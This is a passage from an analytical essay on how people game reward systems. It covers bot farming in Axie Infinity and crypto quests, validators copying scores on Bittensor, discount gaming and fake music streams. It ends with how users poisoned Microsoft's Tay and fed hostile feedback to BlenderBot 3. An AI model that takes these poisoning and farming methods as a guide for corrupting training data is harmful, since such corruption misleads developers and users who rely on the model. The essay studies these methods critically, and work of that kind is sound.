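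According to Fortune (2021), the game had 30,000 daily users in April 2021, and by August a newcomer had to spend more than $600 to start. Daily users peaked at about 2.7 million that November. Many players could not afford the pets and borrowed them from a manager, who took a share of their earnings. Naavik, a games consultancy, estimated that at the height of the boom even low-ranking players made more than $30 a day. The minimum wage in the Philippines, where the game was most popular, was about $8.45 a day.

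Those earnings depended on newcomers. Players wanted SLP for breeding, and breeding was profitable because each new player needed three Axies. Once growth slowed, fewer people needed Axies, but the game kept paying for every win. In February 2022 Sky Mavis announced that players were earning four times as much SLP each day as they spent on breeding. SPIN.ph's *SLP earnings in Axie Infinity will ‘sunset’ to zero in adventure mode* (2022) reports that the company warned of "total and permanent economic collapse".

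The company stopped paying SLP for daily quests and for adventure mode, which had paid up to 50 SLP a day. According to Unbox.ph, the expected savings were about 45 million SLP a day from the quests and 130 million from adventure mode. That 130 million equals the full daily reward for 2.6 million accounts, so a very large number of accounts must have routinely collected the maximum.

The cuts didn't bring players back. The Star's *‘Axie Infinity’ was losing gamers even before record crypto hack* (2022) reports 1.48 million daily users in late March, down 45% from the peak. A theft of about $600 million from the game's blockchain was discovered the next day, so it can't explain that decline. By the summer, about 368,000 people a week were playing, according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Active Users, NFT Prices Continue To Decline After Bridge Reopening*. Naavik calculated that one of the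 best players in the world, with no manager to pay, could then earn 44 cents a day.

### Bots or falling demand?

People gamed Axie Infinity during the boom. Sky Mavis banned bots from breeding events in June 2021, after a dispute over how someone had bred the millionth Axie. BitPinas' *42,000 Axies Banned Over Multi-Account Abuse* describes a wave of bans against people who ran several accounts. The company had to revise those bans because an error in its detection software had also caught innocent players.

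Still, falling demand looks like the main cause of the collapse in 2022. Bots alone could explain a fourfold gap between SLP earned and SLP used only if they collected three quarters of all the SLP, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of their share. Blockworks notes that StepN, a competitor with a similar business model, also collapsed, which suggests a weakness in that model.

DL News' *Axie Infinity token jumps 123% as game devs push major rewards change* says that the game ran short of new players, then token values fell, and then bots took over. It gives no counts to support this order, but the order is plausible because, as in the example above, bots can keep playing for much lower earnings than people can.

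One of the company's remedies also hurt honest players. Shortly before November 2021, Sky Mavis cut rewards for the lowest-ranked players to zero, which left bot farms and weak players with little reason to stay. The players just above them then had nobody easy to beat, so their ratings and pay fell. In a simple model by Naavik, a player rated 1,200 in November who got no worse at the game would have dropped to about 950 by the following June. At the prices of that time, the drop would have cut daily earnings from 13 cents to less than 3.

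### The end of SLP rewards in Axie Origins

Bots became a more central problem in Axie Origins, a newer version of the game that Sky Mavis released in 2022. According to BitPinas' *Sky Mavis Halts SLP Rewards in Axie Origins to Curb Bot Farming*, the company said that the number of players shrank while the SLP rewards in ranked battles stayed the same, and that farmers used bots to collect those rewards at the higher ranks. Sky Mavis stopped paying SLP in Origins on January 7, 2026.

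Axie Infinity's *Lunacian Lounge Episode 2 Recap* summarizes a question-and-answer session with staff. One employee said that SLP farming was "accelerating so fast" that another month of it would have endangered the company's plans. Another said that the developers had spent years on "cat-and-mouse bot detection". Neither said how many bots there were or how much SLP they had collected.

Jeff Zirlin, a co-founder, also noted that in 2025 players had burned 250 million more SLP than the game issued. The supply therefore shrank over the year, unlike in 2022. Both statements can be true if the farming took off late in the year, or if the company objected to paying bots regardless of the total supply. But Sky Mavis had another reason to stop the rewards. It had paused work on new features for Origins to concentrate on other projects, and ending a reward is much cheaper than redesigning a game.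 Ending the rewards stops people from farming SLP in Origins, but honest players lose them too.

### Rewards that players can't transfer

Two weeks later, Sky Mavis changed its AXS rewards too. Axie Infinity's *Origins S16 is LIVE!* announced that the top 2,000 players of the season starting on January 21 would share 80,000 bonded AXS, or bAXS. Each bAXS is backed by one AXS. Players can use it in the game for breeding and other purposes, but they can't send it to another account. To sell it, they have to convert it into ordinary AXS and pay a fee. BlockchainGamer.biz's *Axie Infinity replacing AXS rewards with new AppToken bAXS* explains that the fee goes to the game's treasury and is lower for players with a higher Axie Score, a measure of reputation.

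The January announcement did not specify the size of the fee. If it were 40% for a new account and 5% for a trusted one, an operator with 500 new accounts that each earned $20 would keep $6,000 of the $10,000. If he could move all the tokens to one trusted account, he would keep $9,500, so the fee would not work without the ban on transfers.

He could also try to raise the score of every account. This would save him 35% of $20, or $7 per account, so it's worthwhile only if a good reputation costs less than that to build. For an account that earns $1,000, the saving is $350. The fee is therefore a better defence against crowds of small accounts than against a few successful bots, and Sky Mavis had complained of bots at the higher ranks. (Crypto quests, which pay people for small online tasks, use entry thresholds in a similar way.)

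Users can buy part of their reputation. Sky Mavis' *What is Axie Score?* lists gameplay, community participation, contributions to the treasury and ownership of assets as the four things the score reflects. A farmer with money can raise the last two by paying fees and buying assets. Voting takes little effort, yet in an earlier post about the score, Axie Infinity announced a badge worth 9,001 points for anyone who had voted on one particular proposal. Honest newcomers start with as little reputation as new bots.

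Farmers may also be able to avoid the fee. *Lunacian Homecoming*, an official history of Axie Infinity, says players can stake bAXS (lock it up for a time) to earn AXS. It also says they can use bAXS to make runes and charms, which players could sell when Sky Mavis introduced them in 2022. If players can still sell these items, a farmer could make them with bAXS and sell them. Whether that earns more than paying the fee depends on prices and on how large the fee turns out to be.

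### What happened to the bots

The price of AXS rose 123% after the announcement, according to DL News, but this is not evidence that gaming of the rewards fell. The game had given players about 10 million AXS in 2025, and investors expected far fewer tokens to reach the market in future. The price also jumped before bAXS went live in February, so farmers had barely had time to react.

Sky Mavis had extended bAXS to its other main game modes by April 2026. That month, the trade site article *Axie Infinity Origins Season 17 Rolls Out Enhancements and Updates* reported that the company had permanently banned 241 accounts in a recent crackdown on people with several accounts, and that it would check the rankings after each stage of the season before paying anyone. So people were still running multiple accounts, and the company still needed the detection work it had hoped to avoid. The number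 of bans doesn't show whether cheating rose or fell, since better detection would also lead to more bans. Sky Mavis does not appear to have published counts of bots or active players before and after the change, so the change's effect is unknown.

### Who made money from trading

People can also profit from these games by trading items. *NFT Games* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied trade in the pets, land and other items of 12 games up to mid-2023. For each resale, it subtracted the previous price from the new one. According to the abstract, traders lost money on average in nine of the 12 games. In the paper's results, only five of those games have a negative average. The other four have a positive average, but the median or the most common result is negative.

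Axie Infinity looks profitable by this measure, with an average gain of $197 per resale and a median gain of $145. But the method counts only resold items. A player who bought an Axie for $200 in 2021 and still had it when the cheapest ones cost $2 has lost almost all of that money, and the loss doesn't appear in the data.

Gao and colleagues also treat the first sale of every item as income for the developer, and conclude that developers took most of the profit. That assumption doesn't fit Axie Infinity, where players bred and sold pets themselves. The researchers leave out what people earned by playing, which they consider trivial next to the price of an item. It wasn't trivial at the peak of the boom, when players earned more than $30 a day by Naavik's estimate, enough to cover in a week the $203 that an average Axie cost.

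The study includes no attempt to identify bots, and it treats each wallet (a blockchain account) as one person, although one person can own many. It provides useful evidence about speculation in these games but little about how much of the play was genuine.

### Pixels and rewards that respond to player data

Axie Infinity paid players according to rules that its staff wrote. The matchmaking software adjusted to wins and losses, but the payment for a given result changed only when someone at Sky Mavis, the game's developer, changed it. As with an airline's points, farming the rewards cost the company money but did not corrupt a model.

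Pixels, a farming game on the same blockchain as Axie Infinity, once had more than a million active wallets a day and later fell well below that. The drop is hard to interpret, because some of the wallets presumably belonged to reward farmers, and the game is better off without them. Its developer says its newer system, Stacked, uses data about players to decide whom to reward, when and with what. This moves Pixels closer to a system that users could corrupt.

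The company judges rewards by the *return on reward spend*, which is the revenue from players divided by the value of the rewards they received. If players get $1,000 in rewards and spend $1,100 in the game, the return is 1.1. A return above 1 can still be a loss, because some players would have spent money anyway. If similar players who got no rewards spent $900, the $1,000 in rewards brought in only $200. To measure this, a company has to withhold the rewards from a randomly chosen group of players.

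Farmers could exploit such a system by imitating the players it rewards. Suppose the system has learned from its data that newcomers who buy a $5 pass in their first week usually spend another $40 later, so it gives them $15 in rewards. With 1,000 honest newcomers, it pays out $15,000 and takes in $45,000, or $3 for every $1 of rewards. Then a farmer buys the pass on 1,000 accounts, collects $15 on each and makes a profit of $10,000.

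The overall return is now $50,000 divided by $30,000, or about 1.7, which still looks healthy even though half the rewards went to a farmer. If the system retrains on these records, it will estimate that a newcomer with a pass is worth $25 instead of $45, and may offer less to the honest ones. The gaming would then have reached the training data and made the system's decisions worse. This example is hypothetical, but a high return reported by the company would not rule out such gaming.

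### How Bittensor pays for AI work

Bittensor is a network that pays people in its own token, TAO, for contributing AI work. It consists of *subnets*, each a market for one kind of work, such as answering prompts or translating text. *Miners* do the work and *validators* score it. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed records of 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In that period, 41% of the new tokens in a subnet went to miners, 41% to validators and their backers, and 18% to the subnet's creator.

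Each validator has a *stake*, the amount of TAO that it and its backers have locked up. The network uses these stakes to limit inflated scores. If validator $i$ has a share $S_i$ of the stake and gives miner $j$ the score $W_{ij}$, the highest score that counts is

$$\bar W_j = \max\Big\{w : \sum_{i:\,W_{ij}\ge w} S_i \ge \tfrac12\Big\}$$

A score counts in full only if validators with at least half the stake gave that score or higher. Suppose three validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Validators with 60% of the stake gave at least 0.4, but only 25% gave more, so the 0.9 is reduced to 0.4. The network then averages the scores, weighted by stake, which gives the miner 0.36 instead of the 0.485 it would get without the limit. The miners' portion of the tokens is divided in proportion to these averages.

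This works much like the median in the canteen, except that the weight of each vote depends on the money staked. If the generous validator had half the stake, its 0.9 would count in full. In a typical subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake.

### Performance and pay

Lui and Sun calculated how closely pay correlated with stake and with performance within each subnet. A correlation of 1 would mean that pay rises in perfect proportion to the other measure, and 0 would mean that they have no such relationship.

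| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | about 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Lui and Sun conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth far more than good work. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion about miners, because they measure a miner's performance by a "trust" score that comes from the validators and have no independent test of the work. They also describe this score as reflecting how far validators agree. If validators all agree that a miner is mediocre, high trust and low pay are both appropriate.

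Miners' high pay may explain their large stakes, rather than the reverse, because miners who earn a lot may leave their earnings staked. In the formula that Lui and Sun give, a miner's pay depends on the validators' stakes and scores, not on the miner's own stake. Both researchers work at FLock.io, a company with its own interest in decentralised AI. The data end the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so the network may behave differently now.

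Lui and Sun suggest several remedies, including basing miners' pay partly or wholly on trust. In their calculations, this raised the correlation between performance and reward by up to 0.36. But they recalculated old payments on the assumption that everyone would have behaved the same under the new rule. Björkegren and colleagues' experiment in Kenya gives good reason to doubt that assumption, because people changed their behaviour once they could see what was rewarded.

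Another proposal would limit any single wallet's influence by ignoring stake above the 88th percentile. On past data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. A large holder could get around the limit by dividing their stake among many wallets.

### Copying other validators' scores

Testing miners takes time and computing power, but validators' pay depends on agreeing with the majority. A lazy validator can therefore skip the tests and copy the scores that others have published. This is gaming, because the network pays validators to judge the work. The copied scores can still be accurate if someone else did the testing and the miners haven't changed since.

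When validators copy each other's scores, their agreement is no longer evidence that the scores are right. Ten validators who give a miner the same score after ten separate tests are probably right, but if nine of them copied the tenth, only one test was run, and any mistake or bribe behind it passes into all ten scores. The majority vote in Everitt and colleagues' proof has the same weakness.

Lui and Sun mention copying only in passing and don't measure how common it is. To discourage it, they suggest paying validators more for "consensus quality", measured by how closely a validator's scores match the median. A validator who copied the median exactly would do very well, so the change would probably make copying more profitable. The network would instead have to reward something a copier can't supply, such as a correct score for a miner that nobody else has tested yet.

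## Records from loyalty programmes, crypto quests and paid posting

Shops, airlines and card companies give customers points that work much like a game's tokens, except that the company sets their value and keeps the records private. There is therefore less public evidence of how people game loyalty programmes than there is for blockchain games. Companies that sell fraud protection publish large totals for "loyalty fraud", but alarm about fraud helps them sell their products, and a single total can combine stolen points with points gained through loopholes or fake accounts.

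### Theft, loopholes and multiple accounts

A thief who guesses a traveller's password and spends her airline miles has stolen from her, but he hasn't gamed the airline's reward. She earned the miles by flying, and the theft falsifies only the record of how she spent them, so the record of her flights is still accurate.

Customers who exploit a loophole use their own names and keep to the rules. In 1999 the Californian engineer David Phillips noticed that a food company was giving 1,000 airline miles for every ten bar codes, and that its pudding cost 25 cents a cup. He bought about 12,000 cups for some $3,000 and collected more than 1.2 million miles. A decade later, the US Mint was selling dollar coins at face value with free delivery. Some Americans bought them in bulk on reward cards, then deposited the coins to pay off the card bill, until the Mint stopped accepting cards for the coins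 in 2011. These purchases were all real, so they would mislead only a model that treated them as a sign of what people like, which would greatly overestimate how much Phillips liked pudding.

Someone who opens 50 accounts to claim a new-customer discount 50 times usually breaks the rules, and also adds 49 nonexistent customers to the company's records. *Elon Musk's X Sues Bitcoin Account Network It Says Farmed £207,000* (Torpey, 2026) describes a similar allegation in a case the social network X brought in London in September 2026. X accuses two users of running a cluster of Bitcoin accounts as one operation, faking engagement and collecting at least £207,384 from a programme that shared revenue with people who post. X says investigating the accounts and shutting them down cost it at least £75,000, over a third of the alleged payout. No court has tested these claims yet.

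### When customers wait for a discount

A company that sends discounts wants to know their uplift, the extra purchases an offer causes. As with the rewards in Pixels, it needs a random group that gets no offer for comparison:

$$\text{uplift} = \Pr(\text{buys} \mid \text{offer}) - \Pr(\text{buys} \mid \text{no offer})$$

Suppose 60 of every 100 customers buy a $100 lamp without an offer and 65 buy it with 15% off, an uplift of 5 percentage points. Then 20 of the 60 who would have paid full price notice that hesitant customers get discounts, and wait to buy until they get one too.

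| Per 100 customers | Buy without offer | Buy with offer | Measured uplift | Revenue without offer | Revenue with offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | 60 | 65 | 5 points | $6,000 | $5,525 |
| 20 wait | 40 | 65 | 25 points | $4,000 | $5,525 |

When nobody waits for a discount, offering one loses money, because five extra sales at $85 don't make up for taking $15 off the other 60. Once 20 people wait, the same discount appears to add $1,525, so a model that learns from these results will recommend it for everybody. The shop then earns $5,525 instead of the $6,000 it earned before anyone waited, and its customers have learned that waiting gets them a discount.

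A model that targets individuals makes a worse error. If it can pick out the 20 who wait, it measures an uplift of 100 points for them, because none buys without an offer and all buy with one. For the other 80, the uplift is about 6 points. The model therefore prioritises the customers on whom the discount is most wasted, since all 20 would have paid full price if they hadn't expected an offer.

Random assignment doesn't prevent this error. The experiment correctly measures what happens if the shop withholds today's offer from people who expect one. To measure what would happen if the shop gave up discounts and everybody knew it, the shop would instead have to keep a group of customers off discounts until they stopped expecting any, which could take months.

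Counting purchases over a longer period is cheaper and corrects part of the error. If 15 of the 20 give up and pay full price within a month, 55 customers will have bought without an offer, and the measured uplift will be 10 points instead of the 25 recorded by a company that counts only same-day purchases.

### Waiting or getting used to discounts

Discounts can also become less effective without customers acting strategically. Someone who got 20% off last week may find 12% disappointing. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov, 2025) reports signs of this at a large American online retailer of home decor, which emails each customer a daily coupon for 10%, 12%, 15%, 17% or 20% off.

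They built software that learns from customers' purchases, site visits and email clicks. It sends a customer with features $x$ the coupon $v$ that maximises

$$(1-\lambda v)\,q(x,v)$$

where $q$ is the estimated chance that the customer buys that day. An employee adjusts $\lambda$ to keep the cost of discounts within budget. When $\lambda$ is 1, the software maximises expected revenue. A 20% coupon then beats a 10% coupon only if it makes the customer at least 12.5% more likely to buy, because the retailer keeps 80 cents of each dollar instead of 90.

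In a randomised test on 20 million customers, the software brought in 4.5% more revenue over 11 days than the retailer's previous method. It became the default a few months later. The retailer retrains it periodically, so anything customers do to get better coupons can reach the training data.

Customers could influence it fairly easily, because the features that best predicted sensitivity to discounts included clicking on the emails, visiting the shopping cart in the past few days, and using coupons for a large share of past orders. (Alibaba's customers put slightly more into their carts after getting discounts on what was there.) Baek and colleagues welcome this because it rewards customers for engaging with the retailer's emails. But a customer who clicks on every email and buys only at 20% off would look just like the bargain hunters the software is meant to find, even if she would have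 paid more. Baek and colleagues did not test whether anyone does this.

A big discount in the past week had the opposite effect, making customers less responsive to the size of the next coupon. To examine this further, the retailer gave 150,000 customers a random coupon every day for 11 days. In seven of eight comparisons, customers bought more often if their best recent coupon had been small. When the researchers looked back four days, for example, these customers were 30% more likely to buy if the new coupon was small and 16.5% more likely if it was large.

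The largest difference, 137%, came from looking back seven days, and it is probably the least reliable because it may rest on only a handful of purchases. Fewer than one customer in a thousand bought on a given day, and only one in 128 would get seven small coupons in a row by chance.

The random coupons don't show whether customers were waiting for better offers. Suppose a customer is offered 20% off a lamp on Monday and ignores a 12% offer on Thursday. She may have got used to better offers, she may have learned on Monday that 20% coupons exist and be waiting for another, or she may have bought the lamp on Monday. Baek and colleagues' theoretical model covers only the first explanation, because its customers remember past offers but don't think about future ones.

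The retailer could tell the first two apart by promising a randomly chosen half of its customers that no coupon above 12% will arrive this month. This would change what those customers expect but not what they have already received, so it would give a reason to buy to anyone who was waiting for a larger coupon, but not to someone who merely finds 12% disappointing.

The answer matters because a remedy for one problem can make the other worse. If customers forget an offer after three days, the best schedule in the model may be a repeating cycle such as 15, 15, 15, 12, 12, 12 and 20% off. The poor offers let customers forget the last good one, so the 20% coupon works better. But a customer who notices the pattern will shop on the seventh day. The retailer's own software plans only one day ahead, so its coupons are harder to predict.

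### Eighty million crypto quests

Blockchain companies also run loyalty schemes, in which users earn points for completing "quests", small tasks such as sending a token or trying out a lending service. In *Quest Love*, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) analysed one company's records from 2024, which cover 43 quests, 80 million completions and 1.2 million addresses (blockchain accounts), or about 67 completions per address. The company chose to remain anonymous, so outsiders can't check the records against its public blockchain.

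The points had no cash value at first, but the company had not yet issued a token, and users could guess that it would later give tokens to those who had been active (an airdrop). The company then announced an airdrop and said that it had already taken a snapshot of users' activity, so further quests wouldn't count. Quest completions fell by 29.5% in the first week and 61.7% within two weeks. They fell again when the airdrop began, and the total decline over 11 weeks was 93.5%.

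The drop in activity is strong evidence that most of it depended on the expected reward, though there was no comparison group. It isn't evidence that the activity was fake, because a student who did every quest by hand in the hope of free tokens would also have stopped. Al-Chami and Clark calculate that almost no users stayed, but one of their two retention rates is −0.183%, and a share of users can't be negative.

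The number of completions was most closely linked to cost, with a rank correlation between −0.84 and −0.90. Many people did quests that cost under 10 cents in fees, and hardly anyone did those that cost more than a dollar. Quests that offered more points didn't attract more people, partly because the company gave more points for harder quests.

When the company added a reward of 10 cents to a quest that about 3,500 users normally completed, completions rose more than twelvefold to 44,196, then dropped back once the reward ended. In another week it paid for two quests, and users completed the cheap one in large numbers but ignored the one that cost more than it paid. A person with one address gains little from a 10-cent reward, whereas a farmer with 5,000 addresses would collect $500 before fees. The surge therefore suggests farming, though some users may just have preferred a quest that paid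 something to one that didn't.

### What a holding requirement removes

At the researchers' suggestion, the company restricted some quests to addresses that held a minimum amount of tokens, usually worth between $1 and $10. Users keep these tokens, so the requirement only ties up their money. At $10 per address, an ordinary user needs $10, while a farmer with 5,000 addresses needs $50,000. Like Axie's reputation fees, the requirement burdens people with many small accounts the most.

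When the company introduced a requirement of about $10 on one quest, completions fell 91%, from 268,104 to 23,923. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, because the requirement began in the second week after the snapshot announcement, when completions across all quests fell 45.7%. If this quest had fallen at the same rate, it would have had about 145,600 completions, and the actual number was 84% below that. The same adjustment reduces the fall for another quest, with a requirement of about $5, from 75.8% to 55%.

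The adjusted figures are probably a little too low, because the total includes the quests with the new requirements. Completions rose by 112.8% and 33.4% when the company dropped the two requirements ten weeks later, which suggests that the requirements had kept people out.

But the records don't show whom they kept out. An address that did the quest one week and disappeared the next may have belonged to:

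- a farmer who didn't want to tie up $50,000
- a person with only $3 in the account
- a casual user who saw no point in buying an unfamiliar token to earn a few points

All three produce the same records. The remaining addresses may not be genuine either, because a farmer with enough money can meet the requirement. Without a set of addresses known to be bots, nobody can work out what share of the lost completions came from farming. People with little money also avoid costs, a behaviour that Al-Chami and Clark say is typical of bots.

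They propose better tests. A company could require users to hold the tokens for days or weeks, which would force farmers to split their money among their addresses and leave a visible pattern of transfers. It could also set the reward slightly below the cost of the quest. People who wanted to try the service anyway would welcome the subsidy, but farmers would lose money on every address.

The best hint of automation was how quickly users claimed rewards in a separate scheme. The company put $500 a day into a pool from which users could claim 1 or 2.5 cents each. The pool lasted 12 hours on the first day and 27 minutes on the ninth. On the seventh day, the company refilled it late, yet about 1,500 claims arrived within two minutes. It seems unlikely that 1,500 people were waiting to claim such small amounts. The timings are imprecise, however, because the company blocked some repeated requests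 and processed claims in batches.

Companies may prefer not to find out how many of their users are bots, because a high user count impresses investors and a company that removes its bots appears to lose most of its customers. Al-Chami and Clark expect many projects to ignore bots for this reason, though they base this on their own assessment of the incentives rather than a survey.

### Bonus hunters on EOSIO

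*Characterizing EOSIO Blockchain* (Huang, Tyson and colleagues, 2020) describes a better way to identify bots. On the EOSIO blockchain, only an existing account can create a new one, so the records show which account created which. The paper covers 1.24 million accounts over roughly the network's first year, up to May 2019.

They began with accounts that had created more than 30 others, and checked whether the created accounts used the same apps at the same times. This flagged 351,560 accounts in 2,363 groups. They then trained a classifier to find bots among the customers of services that hand out free accounts, where knowing which account created another is less informative. Together, the two methods flagged 381,008 accounts, or 31% of all accounts.

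They attributed 158,147 of these to bonus hunters, who exploited three kinds of offer. Some apps gave a daily reward for logging in, such as a free lucky draw. Some gave each account a limited number of free tokens. Others rewarded users for inviting friends, and bonus hunters invited their own accounts. Far fewer people than accounts were involved, since the groups contained about 150 accounts on average.

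The count of bonus hunters is meant as an upper estimate. It includes any flagged account that directed more than half of its activity at popular apps with such offers, even if it used those apps for something else. The count of bots is more reliable, but less so than the classifier's accuracy of 99.56% suggests. Huang and colleagues shuffled the known accounts before dividing them into training and test sets, so near-identical accounts from the same group probably ended up in both. When they examined 100 groups by hand, they could identify the purpose of 88.

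Another 139,271 accounts inflated the popularity of apps by sending them money and getting almost exactly the same amount back. One app rose to third place in a ranking while receiving such traffic. Unlike the bonus hunters, who exploited fixed offers, this group distorted a measure that other users might rely on to choose an app.

### Paying people to post about crypto

Kaito, a company that analyses online discussion of cryptocurrencies, gave users who connected their X accounts points, called Yaps, for posts about crypto. The points counted towards Kaito's airdrop in February 2025, and other projects used them to decide who got tokens.

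According to a description on the Korean exchange Coinone, *카이토(KAITO)* (2025), the score measured how much relevant material a person posted, how much engagement it drew from reputable accounts, and how original and insightful it was. Lumiterra, a project that ran a Kaito leaderboard, told its users that a language model assessed insight and originality, and that posts with too little engagement might earn nothing.

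Users soon looked for ways round these criteria. Blockworks' *Yap-to-earn takes over Twitter* mentions claims that repeating the word "reply" in a post had earned hundreds of points. *Kaito Adjusts Crypto Mindshare Algorithm After Backlash* (Okoth, 2025) reports that by June 2025 critics were complaining that people who posted more than 900 replies a day were crowding out knowledgeable contributors. One project, Loud, had captured 60% of the discussion that Kaito measured, but its value fell from a peak of $30 million to $1.4 million within two weeks, so its share of discussion was a poor measure of lasting interest.

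Kaito changed the rules at least three times that summer. In June it said it would exclude posts that were only about rewards or rankings, and limit how many posts counted each week. In July its founder, Yu Hu, conceded that the leaderboard had "swayed too far into allowing noise and farming" (blocmates, *Kaito AI Just Declared War on Bots and Low-Effort Content*), and the company introduced a minimum reputation. In August it stopped counting replies and added filters for new accounts and bought followers. blocmates' *KaitoFail?” New Rules Ignite War Between Big and Small Creator Accounts* (2025) describes protests from genuine users with few followers, who relied on replies to get noticed.

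X ended the scheme on January 15, 2026, by cutting off access to its data and tools for apps that paid people to post. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said these apps had caused a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies to ban InfoFi* (2026) reports that Kaito then closed Yaps. Hu said spam had "largely remained" across crypto discussions despite Kaito's filters, and partly blamed rival schemes with weaker entry requirements. One of those rivals, Cookie DAO's Snaps, also closed, according to The Defiant's *The Year of Slop*.

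It's unclear how much of the spam these schemes caused. Spirkovski's *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* links paid posting to 7.75 million automated crypto posts on January 9, a jump of 1,224%. But Kaito had been rewarding posts for about a year by then, so the scheme alone doesn't explain the sudden jump.

AI-written replies also continued after the ban. X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in July 2026, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). X itself had been paying for engagement through the revenue-sharing programme at issue in the London lawsuit. Also in July, it was using its AI system Grok to remove from the programme accounts that begged for engagement, according to Hutchinson's *X updates its engagement bait detection* (2026).

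### Did Kaito's scoring learn from the posts?

There is no public evidence that Kaito trained its scoring model on the posts it scored. The known changes in 2025 were new rules the company announced. But OAK Research's *Kaito (KAITO)* notes that the company kept its algorithm secret, probably to discourage farming, so outsiders can't rule out that it learned from the posts.

Gamed points could still influence later decisions even if the model that scored posts stayed the same. In July, Kaito introduced a minimum reputation that took account of the Yaps a user already had, so someone who had farmed points in the spring could find it easier to qualify in the summer.

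Keeping the formula secret protected Kaito less than it protected the phone app in Kenya, where people who couldn't see the formula mostly guessed wrong. One likely reason is that Kaito updated points in real time after each post, according to the description on Coinone. Posting is free, so users could try something, see what it earned and try again. A weekly total would have made it harder to tell which posts had earned points.

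*Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (Yang et al., 2025) describes several token rewards for users of the social network Farcaster. One of them, MOXIE, gave fixed weights to posting, replying and locking up tokens, which Yang et al. consider more prone to gaming. Farcaster also used a secret algorithm to limit farming. The researchers report that users immediately exchanged their rewards for better-known cryptocurrencies. This suggests that the tokens attracted people who wanted money more than a stake in the network, but honest contributors might sell too.

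### Fake listeners for AI-made music

Music streaming services generally pay according to a song's share of plays, so a fraudster can upload songs and have bots listen to them. Music generators make this easier to hide because the fraudster can quickly make many songs and spread the plays across them. A million plays of one unknown song would stand out, but spread over 10,000 songs they come to only 100 each.

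The French streaming service Deezer reported that by June 2026 it was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on the busiest days. According to PCW Plus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, but up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Fake plays of AI music would therefore have made up at most about 2.6% of all streams. This estimate excludes any fraud that Deezer didn't detect and fake plays of human-made music.

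Deezer doesn't pay royalties for the fake plays it detects. Since 2025 it has also kept AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, and by October 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million of them (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). In July 2026 the company announced that it would delete AI tracks linked to fraud and those that nobody had played for months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*).

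Deezer's exclusion of AI tracks from recommendations stops a farmer from using fake plays to get an AI track recommended to real listeners. But the exclusion depends on how a track was made, so it also removes AI music that people enjoy and does nothing about a musician who streams his own song on mute all night. Deezer needs to detect the fake plays themselves to catch him.

The figures are good evidence that people game streaming royalties on a large scale, but they don't show whether fake plays made Deezer's recommendations worse. Fake plays could do so even if Deezer excluded every AI track. Suppose a thousand bots play the same jazz record and the same children's song between AI tracks, to look human. A recommender that learns from what listeners play together may start offering the children's song to jazz fans. To prevent this, Deezer would have to remove all the bots' plays from its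 training data, including those of real music.

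## Incidents in chatbots and coding assistants

People game rewards on a large scale in loyalty schemes and streaming services, but the public records seldom show what a model learned from it. Developers of chatbots and coding assistants train on their users' behaviour, so an incident there could pass all three steps of the test, though no known case clearly does.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. According to Fortune (2016), the company said Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its replies. Within hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft soon took it offline.

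IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) reports that someone posted a link to Tay's account on the message board 4chan and urged people to flood the account with abuse. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability, which it did not specify. The first step of the test is well supported, since people staged conversations to make Tay misbehave.

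Much of Tay's misbehaviour required no learning, because the chatbot repeated whatever a user wrote after "repeat after me". The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copied from users in this way.

The evidence that Tay learned from users is a few tweets that nobody had dictated. In the best-known one, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum treats this as proof that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. But Microsoft had trained Tay on public data before the launch, and the sentence could have come from that data. Within 15 hours Tay also called feminism a "cancer" and said it loved feminism, which doesn't look like the result of users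 steadily pushing it in one direction.

PromptRiskDB, which reproduces a catalogue of attacks kept by the American non-profit MITRE, states that users skewed Tay's dataset through the "repeat after me" function and that Tay then repeated the language unprompted. This may be right, but Microsoft's statement doesn't confirm it. Establishing it would require tracing the unprompted phrases to particular users and showing that a pre-launch copy of Tay didn't produce them.

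### Hostile users of BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to American adults in August 2022. Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down and say what was wrong with it. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the team retrained the model in large batches instead of updating it live, which gave them time to inspect the data.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter met that definition. But the classifier detects offensive language, and someone who swears at a chatbot may still rate it honestly.

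To check, they had paid judges assess samples of the chatbot's replies. The table gives the share that the judges called good.

| How the user rated the reply | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Thumbs-down as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

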